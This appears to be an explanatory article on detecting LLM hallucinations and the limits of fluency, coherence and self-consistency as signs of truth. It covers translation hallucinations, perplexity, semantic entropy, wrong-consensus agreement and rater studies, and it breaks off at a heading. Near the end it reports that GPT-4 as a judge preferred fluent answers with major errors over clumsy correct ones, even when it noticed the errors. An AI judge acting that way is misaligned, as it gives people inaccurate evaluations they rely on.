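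HaluEval avoids the last problem, but ChatGPT wrote its false replies to be plausible, so it can't show how naturally occurring errors read. The difference between true and false replies nearly disappears in this dataset. The median scores are 0.669 and 0.664, and the upper quartile is higher for true replies.

### Are they more coherent?

Sui and colleagues measured coherence with DEAM, an automatic metric trained to recognise conversations whose meaning has been disrupted. They found that replies with higher narrativity also scored higher on coherence. The usual form of their regression predicts a coherence of 0.652 at a narrativity of 0.518 and 0.660 at 0.620. Its pseudo R-squared, a measure of fit that is 0 when a variable doesn't help prediction, is 0.004.

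The paper's abstract says that hallucinated outputs are more coherent than true ones, but the paper gives no average coherence score for either group. It shows that false replies are somewhat more story-like (higher in narrativity) and that story-like replies are very slightly more coherent, but the abstract's claim doesn't follow from these two results. If narrativity had a correlation of 0.25 with hallucination and 0.06 with coherence, the correlation between hallucination and coherence could be anything from about −0.95 to 0.98.

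Researchers could easily make the missing comparison with HaluEval, which contains 10,000 pairs of true and false replies to the same conversations. They could run DEAM on both replies in each pair and count how often the false one scores higher. However, the false replies were written to be convincing, so a better version would use ordinary answers from current models, checked by fact-checkers who never see the coherence scores.

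### Translation has both kinds of failure

The comparison is clearer in translation, because the source text determines what the output should say. A hallucination in this setting is a translation detached from its source, so it is unfaithful but not necessarily false.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguish detached hallucinations, which are fluent, from oscillatory ones, which repeat themselves. In their examples, both translations are completely wrong, but only the oscillatory one looks wrong. In the detached example, a German sentence about stricter inspections became a solemn remark about blood moving the wheel of history. In the oscillatory example, a sentence about a factory reaching 30 million pizzas in 1995 became a rambling, repetitive one about the United States.

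They also showed that flaws in the training data can determine which failure occurs. They trained small translation models on 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences, plus about 21,000 deliberately mismatched pairs, and tested them on 21 German sentences:

| Mismatched pairs in the training data | Hallucinations | Loops among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Different German sentences, each with a different English one | 7 | 0 |
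| Different German sentences, many sharing the same English one | 9 | 1 |
| The same 21 German sentences, each with many different English ones | at least 16 | 16 |

When a German sentence had a thousand unrelated translations, the model had nothing consistent to learn and fell into loops. When many German sentences shared one English translation, the model often copied that translation word for word, so its output was fluent. The pattern was weaker from English to German, where the last kind of data produced 10 loops. The exact numbers don't matter much because there were few test sentences and the data was artificial, but the fluent outputs were no closer to their sources than the loops were.

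The models' scores on an ordinary test set hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at average quality would have missed the problem. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 33.65 for the model trained without the mismatched pairs and 34.03 for the model that looped most.

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* reports a larger and more natural test, in which professional translators annotated 3,415 German-to-English translations. They found 294 hallucinations, of which 86 were loops and 208 were largely fluent. One turned a sentence about expensive bus and underground tickets in Stockholm into a description of a hotel near the station. The translations were chosen because various detectors had flagged them as suspicious, so the 71% share of fluent hallucinations may not hold for translations in general.

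That study used a conventional translation system, whereas *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) tested ALMA-7B-R, a translator based on Llama 2. ALMA-7B-R hallucinated in 0.01% of translations from English into German and 0.46% of those into Chinese. The rates for the other three languages were in between.

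These rates may leave out many fluent errors. The detector rates how close a translation is in meaning to its source, from 1 to 5, and Tang and colleagues counted scores of 2.5 or lower as hallucinations. A good translation with one invented clause could easily score higher. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) reports that language models do add such material. The additions may be perfectly fluent and only partly or minimally detached from the source, which makes them harder to detect than loops. The kinds of failure also vary with the type of system. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), which covers 100 translation directions, found that large language models mostly failed by producing text in the wrong language, adding extra text or trying to translate without success.

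### What perplexity measures

Readers can judge fluency only by eye, but software can use the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. The usual summary is perplexity. For a text of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, it is

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) ÷ L)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token in the text a probability of 100%. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Fluent, predictable text has low perplexity, and researchers hope that false text has higher perplexity because the model is less certain of it.

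Here are four invented examples, each 20 tokens long:

| Text | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| True, in ordinary words | All 0.9 | 1.11 |
| False, in ordinary words | 19 at 0.9, and a wrong year at 0.05 | 1.28 |
| True, in unusual words | All 0.7 | 1.43 |
| A phrase stuck in a loop | All 0.99 | 1.01 |

Perplexity is not a good measure of truth or coherence. The false sentence has a higher perplexity than the true one with the same wording, but the difference is small because 19 of the 20 tokens have nothing to do with the year. The true sentence in unusual words has a higher perplexity than the false one. The loop is incoherent but has the lowest perplexity of all, because each repetition makes the next more probable.

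Comparing only the year tokens would separate the two ordinary sentences far better, since their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05. But the software would first have to identify the token that carries the fact, and a low probability might only mean that the model could have phrased the fact in several ways.

### How well does it separate true from false?

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, the average log-probability per token (the negative logarithm of perplexity) was the best detector of hallucinated translations that did not need a human translation for comparison. It did about as well as COMET, a quality measure that does need one. So the translation models were usually less certain when they hallucinated, even when the result read well.

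COMET-QE, a version of COMET that scores translations without a human reference, did much worse. It was good at detecting loops but missed almost all of the fluent translations unrelated to their source. For example, it gave a passing score to "The staff were very friendly and helpful" as a translation of a sentence about opening the windows and admiring the view. The researchers suspect this happens because such programs are trained on few very bad translations.

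Even the best detector, log-probability, raised many false alarms. In a sample of 200 translations it flagged, 33% were correct, and many of the rest had ordinary mistakes rather than hallucinations.

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for signs elsewhere in the model. While a translation system writes, it spreads its attention over the words of the source. If nearly all of the attention goes to one uninformative token, such as a full stop, the output may have lost touch with the rest. Their simplest score measures how far the attention is from an even spread:

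score = ½ × (sum of the differences between each token's share and an equal share)

The first score measures how far attention is from being spread equally over the source tokens. With four tokens, an equal share is 0.25, so attention of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.1, while 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.6. A second score compares the attention with that of known good translations. Neither score depends on how the translation reads, and together they outperformed earlier detectors that relied on the translation model alone.

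For question answering, researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose three false answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two true answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in five of the six pairs that combine a false answer with a true one, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

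Narrativity would be a poor detector of hallucinations. If the scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, Sui and colleagues' averages and standard deviations imply an AUROC of about 0.65 for FaithDial, 0.64 for BEGIN and 0.53 for HaluEval, leaving out the partial hallucinations.

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, tested detectors on three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5, with six sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, and wrong ones counted as hallucinations. An existing score, which is calculated from the models' attention without training on labelled answers, had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.59, close to guessing. The paper's own method calculates how much attention each token receives from later tokens, subtracts the token's attention to itself, and trains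 a classifier on the largest results. Its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.89.

The models' internal activity could thus be used to detect errors. But the method requires hundreds or thousands of answers already labelled true or false, and it did worse on questions from datasets it was not trained on. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI do not give to users. Binkowski and colleagues did not test perplexity, so their figures do not show how well it detects errors.

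All the trained detectors did better on answers produced at higher temperatures, even when there were equal numbers of true and false answers. This may be because the errors a high temperature adds come from improbable tokens, which should make them easier to detect than errors to which the model already gave a high probability.

### False answers with high probability

A detector based on probability can't catch a false statement to which the model assigns a very high probability. In an extreme case, Raunak and colleagues repeated 21 mismatched pairs a thousand times each in the training data, and the model reproduced all of the wrong translations perfectly. They did not report its probabilities, but a model that has memorized a sentence normally assigns a high probability to each of its tokens. The same could happen with a popular misconception that appears on thousands of websites.

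A model can make confident errors even without bad training data. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 800 questions with 95% confidence and 200 with 40% confidence. It will get 40 of the first group wrong and 120 of the second. Removing the less confident answers will cut false statements by three quarters, but the remaining 40 will have the same confidence as the 760 true answers. If the model is overconfident, more of the remaining answers will be false.

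When a model lacks a fact and spreads its probability over several guesses, low probability or disagreement between repeated answers can indicate an error. A false claim that the model has learned can have high probability, so detecting it requires checking an outside source.

### Why loops are a better sign than fluency

One detector in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* uses a visible fault, repetition, to find hallucinated translations. It flags a translation if its most frequent four-word phrase occurs at least two more times than the most frequent four-word phrase in the source. It flagged 32 of the 3,415 annotated translations, and all 32 were hallucinations, compared with 8.6% of the whole collection.

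The detector did not flag the other 3,383 translations, but 262 of them (7.7%) were hallucinations. Passing its test lowered the risk of hallucination by less than one percentage point. The detector missed all 208 fluent hallucinations, as one would expect, and 54 of the 86 loops.

These percentages apply to a collection of suspicious translations, some of which the researchers had chosen because this detector flagged them. The asymmetry should hold more generally. A visible fault is useful evidence of an error if such faults are rare in correct text, but the lack of one would be useful evidence of accuracy only if most errors had visible faults, and most don't. As models improve and produce less broken text, the share of errors with a visible fault is likely to shrink further, and fluency will become an even weaker sign of accuracy. Ji and colleagues pass on a similar warning about neural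 translation, which is usually fluent and so can mislead users when it hallucinates.

Repetition is a warning sign only when the task doesn't call for it. Raunak and colleagues' training data included a German line of "mjam, mjam, mjam", correctly translated as a repeated "gobble". The detector allows for such cases by comparing the translation with its source. An open question to a chatbot has no source text to compare with, so software has to estimate how much repetition is normal. Song lyrics and tables would cause false alarms. Awkward phrasing is a weaker sign than a loop, because people often write accurate notes in clumsy sentences.

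Fluent errors can be harder to fix as well as harder to notice. The researchers had the model produce ten alternatives for each of the 200 flagged translations in the sample and kept the one that COMET-QE rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by two thirds. The hallucinations most likely to remain were the fully detached ones, which read well but had nothing to do with the source.

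## Does agreement among a model's answers show that they are true?

Agreement among a model's answers is some evidence that they are true, but it is weaker than it looks. If a model gives conflicting answers to the same question, at most one can be right, unless the question is ambiguous. If it gives the same answer every time, it may have learned either the fact or a mistake. Answers to related questions can also be consistent with each other and still be false.

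### From repeated answers to semantic entropy

In 2023, Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT, which compares each sentence of an answer with other answers to the same prompt. It treats a statement as suspicious if the other answers don't support it. The method needs no reference answers or access to the model's internals.

A related framework, *SelfCheck-Eval*, includes a module based on word counts. Suppose a model writes several answers about Roald Amundsen's ship, totaling 100 words, 40 of them distinct. "Fram" appears five times and "Endurance" once. The module adds 1 to each count and 40 to the total, which gives probabilities of 6 ÷ 140 (4.3%) and 2 ÷ 140 (1.4%). It therefore rates "Endurance" as more suspicious. It also pools words with very similar meanings.

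Counting words or comparing exact answers can mistake a change of wording for a change of mind. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three wordings of one answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by measuring disagreement between meanings. They have a model answer the same question ten times, and software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

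semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

Suppose a model gives ten answers for the year a club was founded: seven say 1920, two say 1934 and one says 1951. The three groups contribute 0.7 × 0.36, 0.2 × 1.61 and 0.1 × 2.30, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different answers would score 2.30. Ten identical answers would score 0, because they form one group with p = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Ten answers of "1920" would score 0 even if the club was founded in 1934, because the formula does not depend on whether the answers are true.

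This version only counts answers, while the standard version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to them. The two performed about equally well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old.

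The software can group answers incorrectly. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as disagreeing when a model gave both as the launch date of a television service. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues turn each claim into questions, collect three new answers to each question, and measure the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Comparing whole biographies would not work as well, because two accurate drafts may cover different parts of a life.

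"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" (Farquhar et al., 2024) aims to detect "confabulations", which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. It excludes mistakes that a model has learned and repeats consistently.

### Results on newer models

Semantic entropy does much worse on some recent models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, compared 13 detectors on seven sets of questions and four models. These are some of the AUROC scores for GPT-5.4:

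| Questions | Standard semantic entropy | TopK | Best of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law, from AA-Omniscience | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Questions about a short passage (SQuAD) | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Questions about long documents | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
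| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

TopK uses token probabilities. It adds the model's average uncertainty among the most probable tokens to the variation in its confidence across answers. OpenAI's software returned only one candidate token for GPT-5.4, so only the variation in confidence contributed to these scores.

Semantic entropy failed mainly because the answers to a question fell into a single group, which made the entropy 0, the same as for a known fact. Among the questions on which the models hallucinated, this happened for 39% in AmbigQA and 99% in the financial summaries. TopK still worked in many of these cases, but depending on the dataset, it rated 21% to 56% of the hallucinations as less uncertain than a typical true answer, compared with 50% for random guessing.

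The 99% figure probably overstates how often the answers agreed. Pawar and colleagues group answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, not by checking whether each implies the other. Two summaries that differ only in one date or amount can have almost identical representations, even though at most one is accurate. A version of entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.75 on the financial summaries, so the answers must have differed in useful ways.

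Answers can also differ without any of them being false. One AmbigQA question is how many people sit on a criminal jury, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

The combined method, Stacked, trains a classifier on both token probabilities and differences in meaning. It was the best or joint best in 11 of the 26 comparisons that could be scored, and within 0.05 of the best in 20. This is reasonable evidence that the two signals complement each other. However, Stacked needs answers already labelled as true or false. Also, on every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one competitor's.

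### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Disagreement among a model's answers shows the part of its error that comes from variance, but not the part that comes from bias. Of the two models described earlier, one always picks the wrong option B, and the other picks the wrong options B, C and D equally often. Averaging ten of the second model's answers cuts its variance from 0.67 to about 0.07 and its total error from 2 to 1.40. Averaging doesn't reduce the first model's error, because its answers are all the same.

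Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern with o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When they averaged up to 32 answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, error-incoherence (variance as a share of error) rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Because models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate. Yet allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that a model is unsure than a cause of its inconsistency.

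The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed about the same or rose as model size increased, although that trend was noisy.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors separately. They call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature 0. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. This agrees with Hägele and colleagues' result for easy questions. As models improve, resampling can detect a smaller share of their remaining errors on such questions.

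Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports what seems to be the opposite effect of reasoning. He tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on and off, which leaves the model itself unchanged. If n answers to a problem are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

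collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

Five wrong answers split 4 and 1 have an index of 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6, while a split of 2, 1, 1 and 1 gives 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The index also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that both modes often got wrong.

The two findings are compatible. Althoubi compares reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. Their measures also differ. A model that gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half has high variance but a collision index of 1.

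### How often do models agree on a wrong answer?

When asked a difficult question repeatedly, models often give the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the runs. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs, or about 37% of all runs.

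GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed with each other less often but were slightly more accurate. When it reasoned step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. In a smaller test of Claude models, the figure was 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7, whose answers agreed more often. For the GPT-4.1 models, the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models and tests, so agreement was always of some use. For Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.74.

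GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every participant who asked, so random sampling alone does not explain these errors. Some of the questions may have faulty reference answers, which would make the model look less accurate than it is.

Agreement can also come from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content for only 35% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 48 questions. Repeating a question with the options in the same order cannot reveal this bias.

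The rates are much lower on tests that are easy for models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 got 75 out of 77 questions right on a law school admission test. It gave the same answer in all five attempts on 75 questions, including the two it got wrong. About 97% of its unanimous answers were therefore right, almost exactly the same as its accuracy on the whole test, so agreement did not help to distinguish true answers from false ones.

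Tan and colleagues also tested how well detectors find self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows mostly from the definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if all the samples agree, so its entropy should be 0, and no true answer can score lower. It is more informative that other detectors also did poorly, and that even classifiers trained on the model's internal activity did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones.

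### Agreement between different questions

Researchers can also check whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other. This is especially useful for forecasts, whose accuracy nobody can check until the outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models' forecasts against ten rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Another is that the probability of an event P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, must equal the probability that both happen.

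They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could bet against each party for 40 cents. The two bets cost 80 cents, and at least one of them pays a dollar. Paleka and colleagues assume a market whose prices move as people trade, which gives this formula for an event's forecast f and its opposite's forecast g:

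violation = −2 log(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, while 89% and 1% score about 0.06, although the sum of each pair is 10 points off 100%. The formula gives the second pair a worse score because an error of a few points matters more near 0 or 100%.

The researchers compared these violations with the forecasters' Brier scores, which average the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. For some rules, including those about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, but violations of other rules barely predicted accuracy. This may be because some rules are too easy to satisfy. A model that answered 50% to everything would pass the test of opposites but fail the conditional one, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

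The correlation is between forecasters, so it can help in choosing a model but not in identifying which of its forecasts are right. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions, the models became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and their accuracy, measured by the Brier score, did not improve. Consistency seems to be a by-product of good forecasting. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, are from 2024.

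Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had more success in getting true answers from coherence. Their software gives a model many claims and searches for the set of "true" and "false" labels that fits together best. It starts with a few random labels, changes one at a time, removes contradictions and usually keeps changes that raise this score:

mutual predictability = Σ log P(label of a claim, given all the other labelled claims)  
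score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The constant α balances the two parts. The software never receives the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, a version of Llama trained on the labels it produced was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels. An earlier method that relied mainly on logical consistency reached 63%. Wen and colleagues could not rule out that Llama's original training data included the benchmark.

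The method fails when the intended concept is not already prominent in the model. In one test, the researchers decided that any poem that mentioned the sun was better than one that didn't, and the method did no better than guessing. Giving every claim the same label would also trivially satisfy mutual predictability, but the ban on contradictions prevents this. Without the ban, the labels rarely all became the same on TruthfulQA but nearly always did when the task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies.

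A worse failure would be for the method to find labels that fit a coherent idea other than truth. If the labels marked every popular belief as true, they might predict each other very well and still be wrong about every popular misconception. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind on data with prominent features unrelated to truth, and all of them did worse. It warns that earlier results on idealized datasets may have been too optimistic.

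*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for the successes. A model has learned from an enormous amount of text, so labels that are coherent according to the model also fit that text. On this account, the evidence that the labels are true comes largely from the original training, and coherence is a way of extracting it. Coherence is much less useful on subjects where the text is mistaken or sparse.

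### Coherence cannot guarantee truth

Philosophers have studied a more general version of this problem. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of statements is more likely to be true. This holds even when the two sets are equally probable to begin with and all the statements come from independent, equally reliable witnesses.

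An invented example shows why. Two sets of three statements have these probabilities before any witness speaks:

| Number of false statements | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 20% | 10% |
| Two | 10% | 50% |
| Three | 60% | 30% |

Three witnesses then report one statement each. Let x be the chance that a witness reports a statement if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true, and let a₀ to a₃ be the probabilities in the table. After the reports,

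chance that all three are true = a₀ ÷ (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

With good witnesses (x = 0.1), set A has an 82% chance of being true and set B has an 87% chance. With poor witnesses (x = 0.6), A is slightly more likely to be true, at 26% compared with 25% for B. Coherence depends only on the statements, not on who reports them. So whichever set a measure rates as more coherent, the other set is more likely to be true with some witnesses.

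These proofs rule out a guarantee, but not a useful tendency. Agreement between witnesses can still be strong evidence under the right conditions.

### Do repeated answers count as independent witnesses?

The most important condition is independence. Each source must also be more likely to report something if it is true, and sources that are wrong should not tend to make the same mistake. Suppose two sources answer a question with four options, each is right 60% of the time, and they agree:

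| How the sources are related | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, with errors spread evenly over three wrong options | 87% |
| Independent, but always choosing the same wrong option | 69% |
| The second copies the first | 60% |

Majority voting relies on the same conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting works if a model is right more than half the time, or if it is right less often but its wrong answers are scattered. With two options, a majority of eleven votes is right about 75% of the time if the model's accuracy is 60%, but only about 25% of the time if its accuracy is 40%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for one small model and on 65.7% for another.

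Answers from one model are independent only in the sense that the software draws each one separately, so an early answer does not influence a later one. The same model produces them all, so a misconception it learned in training can affect every answer. More samples give a better estimate of which answers the model tends to give. A thousand answers of "1920" show that the model nearly always gives that date, which is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but they don't count as a thousand independent pieces of evidence that the date is correct.

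*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) concludes that agreement among a model's answers is "graded evidence, not certification". The paper estimated how much of GPT-4.1's agreement on wrong answers follows from its preference for a particular wrong answer. The share was 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics, where answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

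Errors should be more independent between different models than between repeated answers from one model, but the evidence on how often models share errors is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding paired GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models and examined the GPQA questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected if their errors were unrelated. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs.

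Different methods explain some of the gap between these studies. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had three wrong options, so matches were much more likely. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and they used open questions with many possible wrong answers. Still, models that learn from much of the same text can share its mistakes, so agreement between different companies' chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

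A second model can help detect errors even without giving its own answer. Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answers to a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity. Combining this classifier with a similar one for the first model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Of the four second models compared, a larger one from a different family helped most.

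## Do readers and automatic judges take fluency for accuracy?

Readers and automatic judges often take fluency for accuracy. When researchers made chatbots sound assertive, paid raters reported factual errors in about 2% of the answers, while the researchers found errors in about 25%. In 2023, GPT-4 rated answers with serious factual errors above correct answers written in clumsy English. But readers do better when they have to judge whether what they read is true. The psychological evidence that ease of reading alone makes a statement convincing is also weaker than its reputation suggests.

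### Easy reading and judged truth

Psychologists call the ease of taking in a statement its processing fluency. This differs from the fluency of the text, since a well-formed sentence is still hard to read in pale yellow print. *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) used colour to separate the two. In the study, 229 students saw 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white background, some in clear colours such as red and others in fainter ones such as yellow. They judged the clearer statements true more often, but the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

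Even that small effect is now in doubt. Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies for *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* and found that colour contrast did not affect how true people judged statements to be, although people read the high-contrast ones faster. When they combined their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

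Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, has a more reliable effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The increase was about the same for true and false statements.

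Someone who checks a chatbot by asking it the same question again may find a false date more believable after seeing it three times, just because it is familiar. Rewording the answer probably wouldn't help, since Ye and colleagues did not find a smaller effect when the meaning was repeated in different words.

It is less clear that fluency explains why people believe a chatbot the first time. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* reports that earlier work found a reliable effect only when people saw fluent and disfluent statements together. Nearly everything a modern chatbot writes is fluent, so its users rarely see that contrast. Only five of the 366 results that Ye and colleagues analysed came from experiments that showed repeated and new statements to separate groups, too few to settle the question.

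### How assertive wording hides errors

Experiments with real model output are more informative, because they vary the kind of polish that chatbots have. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound uncertain or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Raters recruited online then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

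| Style of the answer | According to the raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found half as many errors in the uncertain answers as in the authoritative ones, but the raters reported about three times as many. The uncertain answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer facts that could be wrong. Complex language made little difference to how many errors the raters reported.

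The raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only £0.60 to check two answers for several kinds of error, so they had little reason to spend long looking. Majority voting also hid some of the errors they found. If each of four raters had a 30% chance of noticing an error, and a tie counted as half, the vote would record only about 22% of errors.

The researchers' figures are rough too. The 300 sampled answers were spread over five styles, at most about 60 for each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers, too few to show that an authoritative style made the models less accurate. The gap between what the raters noticed and what the researchers noticed is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

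### Wrong answers against short or clumsy ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, come closest to addressing whether readers prefer fluent false answers to clumsy true ones. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the results by hand. For a question about coping with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga, while a correct but ungrammatical version advised the reader to "get with plenty sleep".

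Judges compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned their choices into Elo ratings, which chess players use. All versions start at about 1,000 points, and the ratings R predict how often version A will beat version B, with a tie counted as half a win:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

The crowd consisted of 377 online workers. The "experts" were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not specialists in the subjects of the questions. The ratings included these:

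| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

The crowd rated an answer with major factual errors above both a short correct answer and an ungrammatical one. But it would choose the answer with errors over the short one only 58% of the time, and over the ungrammatical one 51% of the time, which is practically a tie. It would choose the full correct answer over the one with major errors just 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts. So the crowd's problem was more a failure to distinguish polished falsehoods from true answers than a preference for the falsehoods.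 The experts' ratings are less precise because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs.

GPT-4 could recognize major errors, since it chose the full correct answer over the one containing them 97% of the time. But it also chose the answer with major errors over the one with bad grammar 63% of the time. Its written reasons show that it sometimes noticed factual errors and still preferred the longer answer.

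### Explanations that persuade without informing

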